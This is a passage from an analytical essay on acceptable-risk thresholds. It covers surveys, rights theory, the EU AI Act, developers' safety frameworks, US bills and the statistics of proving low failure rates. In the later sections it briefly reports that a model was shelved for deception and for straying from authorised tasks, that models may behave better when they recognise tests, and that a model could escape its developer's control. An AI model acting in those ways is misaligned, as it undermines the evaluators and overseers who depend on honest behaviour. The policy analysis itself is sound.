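The theory works better for shoppers than for safety engineers. A reactor meltdown always needs a special explanation, such as a failed pump followed by a failed backup, and so do most industrial disasters. The theory might therefore allow engineers to ignore the accidents they most need to prevent. They could avoid this by choosing a stricter threshold of abnormality, or by counting every outcome, which Smith also permits. But then they would be using their own judgement, rather than the theory, to decide which risks to take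 seriously. Lundgren and Stefánsson similarly object that a principle does not help people decide what to ignore if it lets them set the threshold wherever they like.

### What the public calls negligible

Finkel and Johnson surveyed 1,350 ordinary people about where the limits should be, asking one group about risk and a separate group about the cost of regulation. The risk survey, conducted early in the Covid-19 pandemic, described a hypothetical consumer product that gives off chemicals or radiation and can cause a rare, incurable and quickly fatal disease. The researchers explained probability to the respondents, then asked at what lifetime risk the danger became too small to think about, and at what level they would object on ethical grounds to ever having to face it.

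Answers varied widely, but the typical respondent called a risk of 1 in 770,000 negligible and a risk of 1 in 570 intolerable. In the other survey, the typical negligible cost was $25 a year and the typical intolerable cost was $775 a year.

The risk that respondents called negligible is very close to the FDA's one in a million. Over a lifetime, HSE's cutoff is more than 50 times higher, and its upper limit for the public is four times the risk that respondents called intolerable. On these figures, the public would want stricter limits than Britain has. However, some respondents may have been thinking of "one in a million" as a common expression for something that hardly ever happens.

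Shrader-Frechette praises the survey but doubts that all the respondents understood the numbers. One gave 1 in 35 as the intolerable level of risk because that was the chance of having to answer a question in class. Of the respondents, 30% got none of four elementary probability questions right, and only 27% got three or four right. The sample was younger and better educated than American adults in general, so a representative sample might do worse.

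She also objects that the question was about a product. Finkel and Johnson wanted to know about risks that people do not choose, but people can usually decline to buy a product. Earlier research suggests that, for the same benefit, the public wants imposed risks to be a thousand times smaller than voluntary ones. The survey also assumed that scientists could know the product's risk exactly, which they almost never can. Different wording might therefore have changed the answers substantially.

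Finkel and Johnson present their figures as a starting point for further work. The figures are useful for that because they show roughly which risks people would agree to ignore when asked about one product. A regulator also needs to know how many such risks the same person will face. Shrader-Frechette cites an estimate that the median American has 1,800 toxic chemicals in their body. If we assume that each carries the "negligible" risk of 1 in 770,000, the combined lifetime risk would be about 1 in 430, which is higher than the level the typical respondent called intolerable.

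Costs add up in the same way. If each of 31 regulations cost a person a "negligible" $25 a year, together they would cost that person an "intolerable" $775 a year. Survey respondents were reminded that separate dangers can add up, but they judged only one, so their answers do not show whether a regulator should apply the cutoff to each risk or to the total.

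## Whether a small risk can violate someone's rights

The case against cutoffs has so far rested mostly on counting expected deaths. But someone exposed to a danger might object that nobody had the right to expose them to it, however few people were likely to die. Philosophers who take this objection seriously believe in side constraints, moral rules that forbid treating a person in certain ways even when doing so would produce more good overall. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five others. Adler concluded that neither welfare nor side constraints could justify a negligible-risk cutoff.

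### Harm and risk

A constraint that protects life can forbid either causing a death or imposing a risk of death. A driver who speeds past a school without hitting anyone infringes nobody's rights under the first kind of constraint, but under the second he wrongs the children by putting them at risk.

A right against harm gives little guidance before someone acts, when nobody knows whom the action will kill. A right against risk seems to forbid almost everything, since anyone who drives to work slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it stops violating a right, and saw no principled way for a theory of natural rights to set that threshold. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), doubted that people have a claim against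 risk as such. David McCarthy defended such a claim in 1997 and held that even the smallest risk of death infringes it.

McCarthy's view is less extreme than it sounds because of Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Someone infringes a right by doing what it forbids, and violates it if they also lack a good enough justification. In an example Adler uses, a starving hiker breaks into someone's mountain cabin and eats the food. The hiker permissibly infringes the owner's property rights, but owes the owner for the food. On McCarthy's view, a careful driver similarly infringes pedestrians' rights but has a good enough reason.

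### The bomb

A negligible-risk cutoff is a simpler solution, since a small enough risk would not infringe anyone's rights. Adler tests this idea with a man who plays Russian roulette on someone else for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. That is a tenth of the lifetime risk that the FDA ignores in beef. A constraint with a one-in-a-million cutoff implies that the man did not wrong his victim, even if the bomb explodes. According to Adler, philosophers who have written about such cases tend to think that he did.

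A defender of the cutoff could reply that it should cover only people who do not mean to endanger anyone. One reason for the exception is that deliberately endangering someone, unlike driving to work, has no benefit. Adler answers that if benefits make the difference, the constraint should mention benefits, and a probability threshold is a poor substitute for them.

He supports this with a case that involves no malice. A chemical kills people with a very rare mutation early and is harmless to everyone else. One form of it also greatly improves those people's health while they live, and the other has no benefit. A factory releases the useless form, and someone with the mutation dies. If the mutation is rarer than the cutoff, then under the cutoff the factory's owner has done nothing wrong, whichever form the factory released. Adler thinks that someone who believes in rights should condemn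 the owner at least for releasing the useless form.

The cutoff might still help people who have to act without knowing what will happen. A rule against any action that might kill someone would stop people from leaving home, so perhaps the rule should forbid only actions above a certain level of risk. Adler doubts that this helps much, because he puts the chance that his driving kills a pedestrian and himself at one in a million or more. A one-in-a-million cutoff would forbid him to drive, and any cutoff high enough to let him drive would also permit the bomb.

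### Benefits large enough to override a right

The main alternative is a constraint without a cutoff that sufficiently large benefits can override. For simplicity, Adler assumes that an activity is permissible only if

benefits ≥ *m* × expected deaths × value of preventing one death

The multiple *m* must be greater than 1, because at 1 the rule would be an ordinary cost-benefit test and would constrain nothing.

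Adler's example is a factory that can choose between a dirty process and a cleaner, more expensive one. The dirty process would cause 10 more deaths a year and save $70 million. At $6 million per death, the deaths count as $60 million, so the dirty process passes a cost-benefit test. Adler thinks it still violates the constraint, because a saving only one-sixth larger than the value of the lives lost is surely not enough. He then makes the risk a hundred times smaller, first keeping the saving the same and then shrinking it by the same factor.

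| Case | Highest individual risk | Deaths a year | Value of deaths | Saving | Saving ÷ value of deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $60 million | $70 million | 1.17 | Wrong |
| Risk falls | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $70 million | 117 | Plausibly permissible |
| Risk and saving fall | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $0.7 million | 1.17 | Wrong |

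In the last two cases the individual risk is the same, at a level many regulators treat as negligible. The verdicts differ because in the last case the company endangers people for very little benefit.

This constraint closely resembles the British duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. HSE would also expect the company to pay for the cleaner process, because $70 million is not grossly more than $60 million. A weakness of both is that nobody has fixed the multiple. Adler commits only to a figure above 1.17 and suggests it is below 117. A process that caused 10 deaths and saved $200 million would be permissible if *m* were 3 and forbidden if it were 4.

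The bomb case is also a problem for the rule. At $6 million per death, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone counts as 60 cents. If the man would pay $100 for the thrill, his benefit is 167 times the expected harm, and he passes at any multiple Adler thinks plausible. He fails only if the rule excludes some benefits altogether, such as the pleasure of endangering another person. Excluding them seems right, but it means the wrong in this case lies in his reason for imposing the risk, which neither the probability nor the multiple measures.

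### Consent, compensation and shared risks

If the victim had freely agreed to sit beside the bomb for $1,000, much of the complaint would disappear. Consent allows a surgeon to impose risks far above any regulator's limit. But a factory cannot get consent from everyone downwind, and if it had to, a single person could close it by refusing.

Compensation is the usual substitute. The hiker can pay for the food afterwards, but nobody can compensate a person who has died, so any payment must be made beforehand, for the risk. At Adler's figure of $6 million per death, a fair price for a one-in-a-million risk would be $6. The price for the bomb would be 60 cents, and putting that sum in the victim's pocket would hardly make the game acceptable. Adler also finds it odd to forbid causing death but accept payment for a risk of death.

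Compensation for risk need not be in money. George Fletcher, a legal scholar, and McCarthy both wrote about groups whose members expose one another to similar risks in a practice that benefits them all. Motorists, for example, endanger one another, and each is free to drive because the others accept the danger. A motorist who imposes much more risk than is usual has taken more from the arrangement than the others have. The usual level of risk would then work as a threshold set by social practice, and perhaps a regulator could adopt it.

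Adler objects that people are compensated by the benefit they get, not by the danger that others face. Suppose that ten neighbours burn a fuel whose fumes endanger them all equally but which gives almost no heat. The exchange is equal, but they gain almost nothing from it. Or suppose that one neighbour has weak lungs and faces twice the risk, but could not keep her house warm enough to live in without the fuel. She may be well compensated even though her risk is above the usual level. Equal exposure is some evidence that an arrangement is fair, but a regulator would still have to find out who benefits.

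### Prospects and victims

Adler's rule adds up everyone's benefits, so a small saving for each of millions of customers could outweigh a serious danger to a few neighbours. Contractualists reject this kind of addition. According to T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person it affects, using principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint must be compared with the complaints of other individuals, one at a time.

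Contractualists disagree about what a person exposed to a risk can complain about. In 1998 Scanlon held that the strength of the complaint depends on how bad the harm would be for whoever suffers it, however unlikely the harm is. He later revised this position. Johann Frick argued in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that a policy should be judged by the prospects it gives each person beforehand.

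Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying but otherwise leaves them unharmed. If doctors choose the second, about 1,000 children will die. A dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the first vaccine is better if we judge by the harm each child ends up suffering. But anyone choosing for a single child might well prefer the second, and this is true for each of the million. Frick concludes that doctors should use the second vaccine, because they can justify that choice to each child.

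Judging by prospects seems to permit too much. If scientists could cure a common disease by experimenting fatally on a few people chosen by lottery, everyone's prospects might improve, yet forcing the losers to take part would be monstrous. Frick replies that each step of a policy must be justifiable given what people know when they take it. Once the lottery has picked someone, the scientists know whom they are about to kill, and that person no longer has anything to gain. The vaccine has no such step, because nobody has to harm a child they can identify.

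Frick's approach gives the same verdicts on Adler's factory for a different reason. Suppose the risks are yearly and 10 million customers, including the neighbours, share the savings equally. In the original case, the most exposed neighbour gains $7 and bears a 1 in 10,000 risk, worth $600 at Adler's figure, so the factory cannot justify the dirty process to that person. When only the risk falls, the neighbour gains $7 for a risk worth $6 and has no complaint. When the saving falls too, the neighbour gains only 7 cents and again has a complaint. These calculations need no multiple, but they depend on who gets the money. If the savings all went to shareholders in another country, the neighbours could object to even the smallest risk.

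Under either kind of contractualism, the size of a disaster does not matter in itself. In the earlier example, the burst dam and the medicine give each person the same one-in-a-million chance of death, and each victim suffers the same loss.

### What the EU AI Act forbids and what it accepts

Lawmakers had to combine rights and risks in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. They meant it to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. They also defined risk as engineers do, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, but its treatment of fundamental rights depends mainly on what people use a system for.

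The European Commission's *AI Act* bans nine uses of AI, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. Most of these bans, like the American Delaney Clause, apply regardless of how likely the harm is. But they have exceptions for particular purposes. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

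Some of the bans also depend on probability. Selling or using an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities is illegal only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The newest ban covers systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may still sell a general image generator that someone could misuse in this way if it has adequate safeguards. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adequate safeguards are state-of-the-art measures that prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Lawmakers did not say how much reduction is sufficient.

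Other uses are legal but "high-risk", such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring people for credit. Providers of these systems must reduce the dangers they identify until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" (Article 9(5), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must judge this for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act gives no number, and Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating the risk. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" to help interpret the phrase. That would be a sensible start, but the British duty applies below a fixed limit on individual risk, which the AI Act lacks.

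The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the dates when the rules take effect. According to a European Commission report, authorities could not enforce the first eight bans until August 2026.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Enforcement of the bans | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
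| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 all nine bans apply, and a company that breaks the newest one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The duty to make remaining risks acceptable does not yet apply to anyone. Lawmakers postponed it partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

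### Can a right have an error rate?

In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Orwat, Bareis and colleagues objected to this approach when the Act was still a draft. They regard fundamental rights as moral boundaries that a government may cross only in narrowly defined circumstances. A numerical scale suggests that a company may infringe a right up to a certain percentage. If a hiring system met a fairness standard but still discriminated against, say, 2% of applicants, meeting the standard would not make that treatment lawful for any of them.

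Legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave also described rights as moral boundaries in a 2022 article on European data protection law. Orwat and colleagues add that some rights, above all the right to human dignity, should never be weighed against other interests. They want regulators to identify the uses of AI where no remaining risk to such rights is tolerable.

Orwat and colleagues also distinguish discrimination from chemical harms. Toxicologists can estimate how many cancers a dose will cause before a regulator decides how many to allow. Researchers can find out why a system discriminates, but discrimination has no equivalent of a safe dose, so any threshold is purely a moral and political decision. This slightly overstates the difference, since the FDA also made a policy choice when it picked one in a million. Their argument about who decides is stronger. Courts and parliaments normally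 determine whether a restriction on a right is necessary and proportionate. Under the draft Act, private standards bodies and companies would make many of these judgments, and the companies would be weighing other people's rights against their own profits.

Gasiola and colleagues replied to this kind of objection in August 2026. They argue that protecting rights and measuring risk are compatible, because someone has to sort AI systems by how much danger they pose unless regulators treat every system alike. In their interpretation of the Act, officials first weigh the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose, then weigh the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it.

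Probability multiplied by severity is part of this weighing, but they consider it insufficient by itself because a terrible but unlikely harm could then count as minimal. Regulators should start with severity and estimate probabilities only for systems that could do serious harm. Severity can be ranked without giving it a monetary value. When a court puts privacy above a company's commercial freedom, it ranks the two for that case, and many such decisions together could produce a rough scale. They think damage to the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose.

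This shows that a regulator can use numbers without treating rights as tradable. It does not fully answer Orwat and colleagues. They could agree that officials need a ranking to decide which systems to inspect first, and still deny that any error rate makes a wrong acceptable to the person who suffers it. Gasiola and colleagues also concede that a very low probability can move a system from the forbidden category to the high-risk one, and a strict defender of rights would object to that.

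The two groups agree more about the danger of leaving the calculation to companies, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A company can report the chance that a single interaction causes harm, which is usually tiny, instead of the chance that at least one interaction during the year does. It can also collect very little data, find no cases of harm and put the probability at zero.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using legal reasoning instead of numbers. Assessors would describe the situations in which people might use a system, from general to specific, and decide which rights each one affects and which should prevail. They could revise their conclusion if new facts came up. This is closer to how courts work, and it avoids false precision. But assessors who accept that a system will sometimes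 be wrong about people still have to decide how often is acceptable.

### False positives in a reoffending score

Orwat and colleagues give the example of software that estimates whether someone will commit another crime. They argue that by classing such tools as high-risk rather than banning them, lawmakers tolerate errors that can put people in prison wrongly, which infringes their dignity. The final EU AI Act bans some of these tools. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank FPF, explains that the ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Such systems count as high-risk.

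Suppose a court uses such a system on 10,000 defendants, of whom 2,000 would reoffend if released and 8,000 would not. All the figures in this example are invented. The system flags 1,400 of the 2,000 and mistakenly flags 800 of the 8,000. If judges detain everyone it flags, 800 people lose their freedom for crimes they would not have committed.

The provider could describe this result in at least three ways. False alarms make up 8% of all assessments (800 of 10,000), they affect 10% of the people who would not have reoffended (800 of 8,000), and 36% of the people in detention should not be there (800 of 2,200). All three figures are correct, but a provider that wanted its remaining risk to look acceptable would choose the first.

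A regulator could not simply borrow a cutoff such as one in a million from chemicals. A defendant who would not reoffend has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongful detention, which is 100,000 times higher. To meet that cutoff, the system could make only one such mistake in 125 groups of this size, and it would probably have to flag almost nobody. A more modest increase in the score at which the system flags someone might reduce wrongful detentions from 800 to 80, but it might also reduce the number of reoffenders caught from 1,400 to 500, and the other 900 would go on to harm people. Orwat and colleagues note that criminal law usually puts more weight on avoiding wrongful convictions, whereas doctors worry more about missing an illness. In some police work, a missed case is the greater danger. Guidance from the European Commission warns that a flawed tool for assessing the risk to victims of domestic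 violence can leave them exposed to further abuse.

It also matters what judges would do without the software. If they would have detained the same 1,400 reoffenders and 1,200 of the others, the software reduces wrongful detentions from 1,200 to 800. Each defendant who would not reoffend then has a 10% chance of wrongful detention instead of 15%, so on Frick's view the court can justify the system to all of them, as long as the errors fall evenly. The case is less clear if the system is judged by who ends up harmed, because some of the 800 would have gone free under the judges alone, and each of them loses as much as each person spared by the software gains.

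These rates are also hard to measure. A court can see whether the people it released reoffended, but not whether the people it detained would have, so someone detained by mistake has no way to prove it.

Few people would say that every trial violates the defendant's rights, even though trials sometimes convict innocent people, so the strict view of rights seems too broad here. Trials are probably acceptable because they concern what the defendant did and let the defendant contest the evidence, whereas a score depends largely on how other people with similar records behaved. Orwat and colleagues cite a case about automated credit decisions in which a Finnish tribunal found it inadequate to judge an applicant's creditworthiness by statistics about other people. If that is the real objection to scores, a lower error rate would not resolve it, and a regulator should first ask whether defendants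 can see the reasons for their score and dispute them before a judge who is willing to overrule it.

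## The thresholds AI developers and lawmakers use now

The EU AI Act requires companies to make the remaining risk of some systems acceptable but sets no numerical limit. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have no numerical limit to meet either. Most thresholds in their own safety policies describe what a model can do. American lawmakers have mainly defined how much harm counts as a catastrophe, without setting a maximum acceptable probability of one.

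### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is the easiest kind to check. It is based on the number of floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) as posing "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. Anthropic endorsed the law but warned that some powerful models might fall below that threshold. In June 2026 the company proposed a federal rule that would start at 10^25 and cover only large developers, according to Quartz (2026).

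A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, such as help a science graduate make a chemical weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues outline one in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

Capability is a better guide to risk than compute, but equally capable models can pose very different risks. A model that can design a dangerous virus is a much greater threat if anybody can download it than if only twenty vetted scientists can use it.

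### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should begin by setting risk thresholds, because these are defined directly in terms of what society cares about. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to accept whatever risk a new model poses once the model is ready to sell. And a risk threshold does not tie the company to particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

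But they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base a release decision on. They therefore recommended that companies set a risk threshold, use it alongside other considerations to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do.

A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows how this would work. Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that 50 people a year want to carry out such an attack and could use the model. They also estimate that a model able to solve problems in the laboratory would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. The added risk is:

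50 × 0.00001 = 0.0005 a year, or 1 in 2,000

That is five times the limit. If safeguards stopped 90% of these people from getting help, the risk would fall to 0.00005, half the limit. The company would then make "can solve laboratory problems" its capability threshold and require safeguards that are at least 80% effective before releasing any model that reaches it.

Outsiders could dispute every step of this reasoning. For example, if there were really 500 would-be attackers, the safeguards would have to stop 98% of them. Critics have much less to dispute when a company starts with a capability threshold, because the company has not said what risk the threshold is supposed to prevent.

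### What the developers adopted

The commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 let them define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Most companies chose capabilities. Google DeepMind, for example, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a few areas in which new capabilities could cause severe harm, including biology and chemistry. Its two capability thresholds are "High", for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", for models that could open up unprecedented ones. The framework requires safeguards for models that reach the High threshold. In May 2026 the company published a separate document on how it meets Californian and European rules, but it still described the earlier framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI,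 2026). One critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework is a weak commitment because it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. Safeguards might count as sufficient whether they stop nine out of ten attackers or all but one in 10,000.

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work. A model reaches the fourth, which is the most exact, if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress. In the policy's example, developers would normally improve training ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement, as much as in two normal years.

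The policy is much less exact about how safe a model must be once it reaches a threshold. For the first weapons threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not define how large an increase is significant. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify the tests and safeguards in advance. That is a good reason not to specify safeguards, but less of a reason to leave out the level of risk they should achieve, because a risk limit can stay the same as technology changes. HSE's limits for individual risk have barely changed since 1988, although the equipment in the plants they apply to has changed a great deal.

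Anthropic's policy used to be firmer. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the first version specified safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

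This may well be true, but the change removed the closest thing the policy had to a tolerable-risk limit. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. HSE asks for a similar comparison, but only for risks below a certain limit, above which ordinary benefits cannot justify them. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

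Companies have acted on their standards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision was reportedly based on deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks, rather than on an estimated probability of harm.

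Anthropic announced in November that it had reached its research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), citing the company's filing for its planned share sale, reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build. The day before the announcement, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

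These decisions show that a standard without a probability can stop a release. But without a probability, outsiders can't tell whether two companies with similar models are accepting similar risks, or whether one company is accepting more risk than it did a year ago.

### How well the frameworks define acceptable risk

Governments have begun to rely on these company policies. In California, a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice and giving regulators a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The Code leaves the level of acceptable risk to developers, but asks them to define risk tiers, mainly by capability, and to justify accepting the risk that remains.

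*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what twelve companies had promised. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion and published a quotation and their reasoning for each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

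No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but that outsiders cannot easily examine this tolerance or notice when it becomes laxer. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

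The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They come from a scheme that one of the researchers helped design, which requires companies to state their risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity. Anyone who thinks such probabilities are meaningless for AI would not mark companies down for omitting them. The scores also measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. But readers need little expert judgement to confirm the finding on risk tolerance, since they can look for the number themselves.

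### "Fifty deaths or a billion dollars"

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal draft from June 2026, used the same figures. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* called that definition precise.

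The federal draft is precise only about severity. It requires "a foreseeable and material risk", a phrase quoted by ArcaMax, but does not define how probable a risk must be to count as material. HSE also chose 50 deaths for its limit on major industrial accidents, but it added a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year.

The law's figures do not distinguish between a hypothetical model with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of causing an incident that kills 60 people and one with a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of causing the same incident, so someone has to decide whether each risk is "material". The definition also does not cover a model that is almost certain to kill 40 people at once, unless enough others are seriously injured or the damage is large enough.

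This matters little in a disclosure law, which only has to define the dangers a company must write about. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its policy for much worse events, such as threats to human existence, and deals with the legal definition in separate documents.

The definition matters more in a bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) explains that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A company spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten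 over $1 billion* (2026) said the draft contained "sensible policies".

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the conditions for intervening in Anthropic's draft bill an "absurdly high bar", according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The department could also never set a standard for what counts as a safe model.

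Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had taken the thresholds directly from California law. He said the thresholds would not free companies from liability or stop the government from using its other powers, but accepted that it might be "time to re-evaluate thresholds". The company also promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

He is right about where the numbers come from, but that does not answer the main objection. California uses the figures to determine what a developer must plan for and report, while the draft would use them to determine when a government may act. Kelly made a similar complaint about agencies that turned the FDA's one-in-a-million cutoff into an upper limit. Requiring the danger to be imminent is also a poor substitute for a probability. A court might reasonably find no imminent danger even if a model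 could have a 1 in 20 chance of helping someone cause an epidemic within the next three years.

### What it would take to show compliance

If lawmakers added a probability limit, such as one in a million, a developer would have to show that its model met it.

Radiation regulators can do this because they can measure the dose and estimate how many cancers each unit of it causes. AI has no equivalent of either. Compute is the closest thing to a dose, since developers can count it, but nobody has a figure for deaths per operation. It is hard to see how anyone could produce one, because two models trained with the same compute may have different safety training and different users. HSE bases its accident rates on years of recorded deaths, but AI developers replace their models every few months, which leaves little time to collect similar data on any one model.

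The alternative is to test the model directly. Let *p* be the probability that a model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it passes *n* of them in a row is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To support a claim that the failure rate is below *p* with 95% confidence, a developer needs a run of successes so long that a model with a failure rate of *p* would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

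(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, the right-hand side is very close to 3 ÷ *p*, an approximation statisticians call the "rule of three".

| Failure rate to support | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

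If a single failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million to support a failure rate below one in a million. A thousand trials without a failure support only a rate below about 1 in 330.

A computer can put 3 million questions to a chatbot fairly cheaply. The main difficulties are making the trials independent and recognising each failure. If testers produce the 3 million questions by rewording 3,000 originals, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, they have in effect run only 3,000 trials and can support a rate of only 1 in 1,000. If the grader misses half of the failures, the developer needs 6 million trials instead of 3 million.

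The trials must also resemble real use, which is the hardest condition to meet. People who want a model to fail will look for the rare question that makes it fail, so a low failure rate on random questions is weak evidence of how often they will succeed. Some models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

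The estimated risk also depends on what counts as one trial. Suppose that a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving fatal advice in any conversation, and that everyone follows its advice. Someone who has 1,000 conversations with it in a year faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is HSE's limit for workers. To show that this person's yearly risk is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 billion conversations without a failure. In reality, most bad advice kills nobody, so fewer conversations would be enough, but the developer would have to know how often bad advice kills to calculate how many.

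None of this can test for catastrophes. A developer can't apply the rule to the chance that releasing a model leads to an epidemic, because that would require releasing the model in 3 million separate worlds.

### A proposal to certify failure rates

In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose a method that needs fewer failures and fewer trials. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then uses a statistical test to show that the system stays below that probability. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

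For an image-recognition system, the test starts with a picture that the system classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian. The test makes many slightly altered copies, perhaps with glare or scratches on the lens, and records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer for each. If these confidence scores follow a bell curve, the curve gives the probability that a score will be high enough to cause a mistake, even if no copy caused one.

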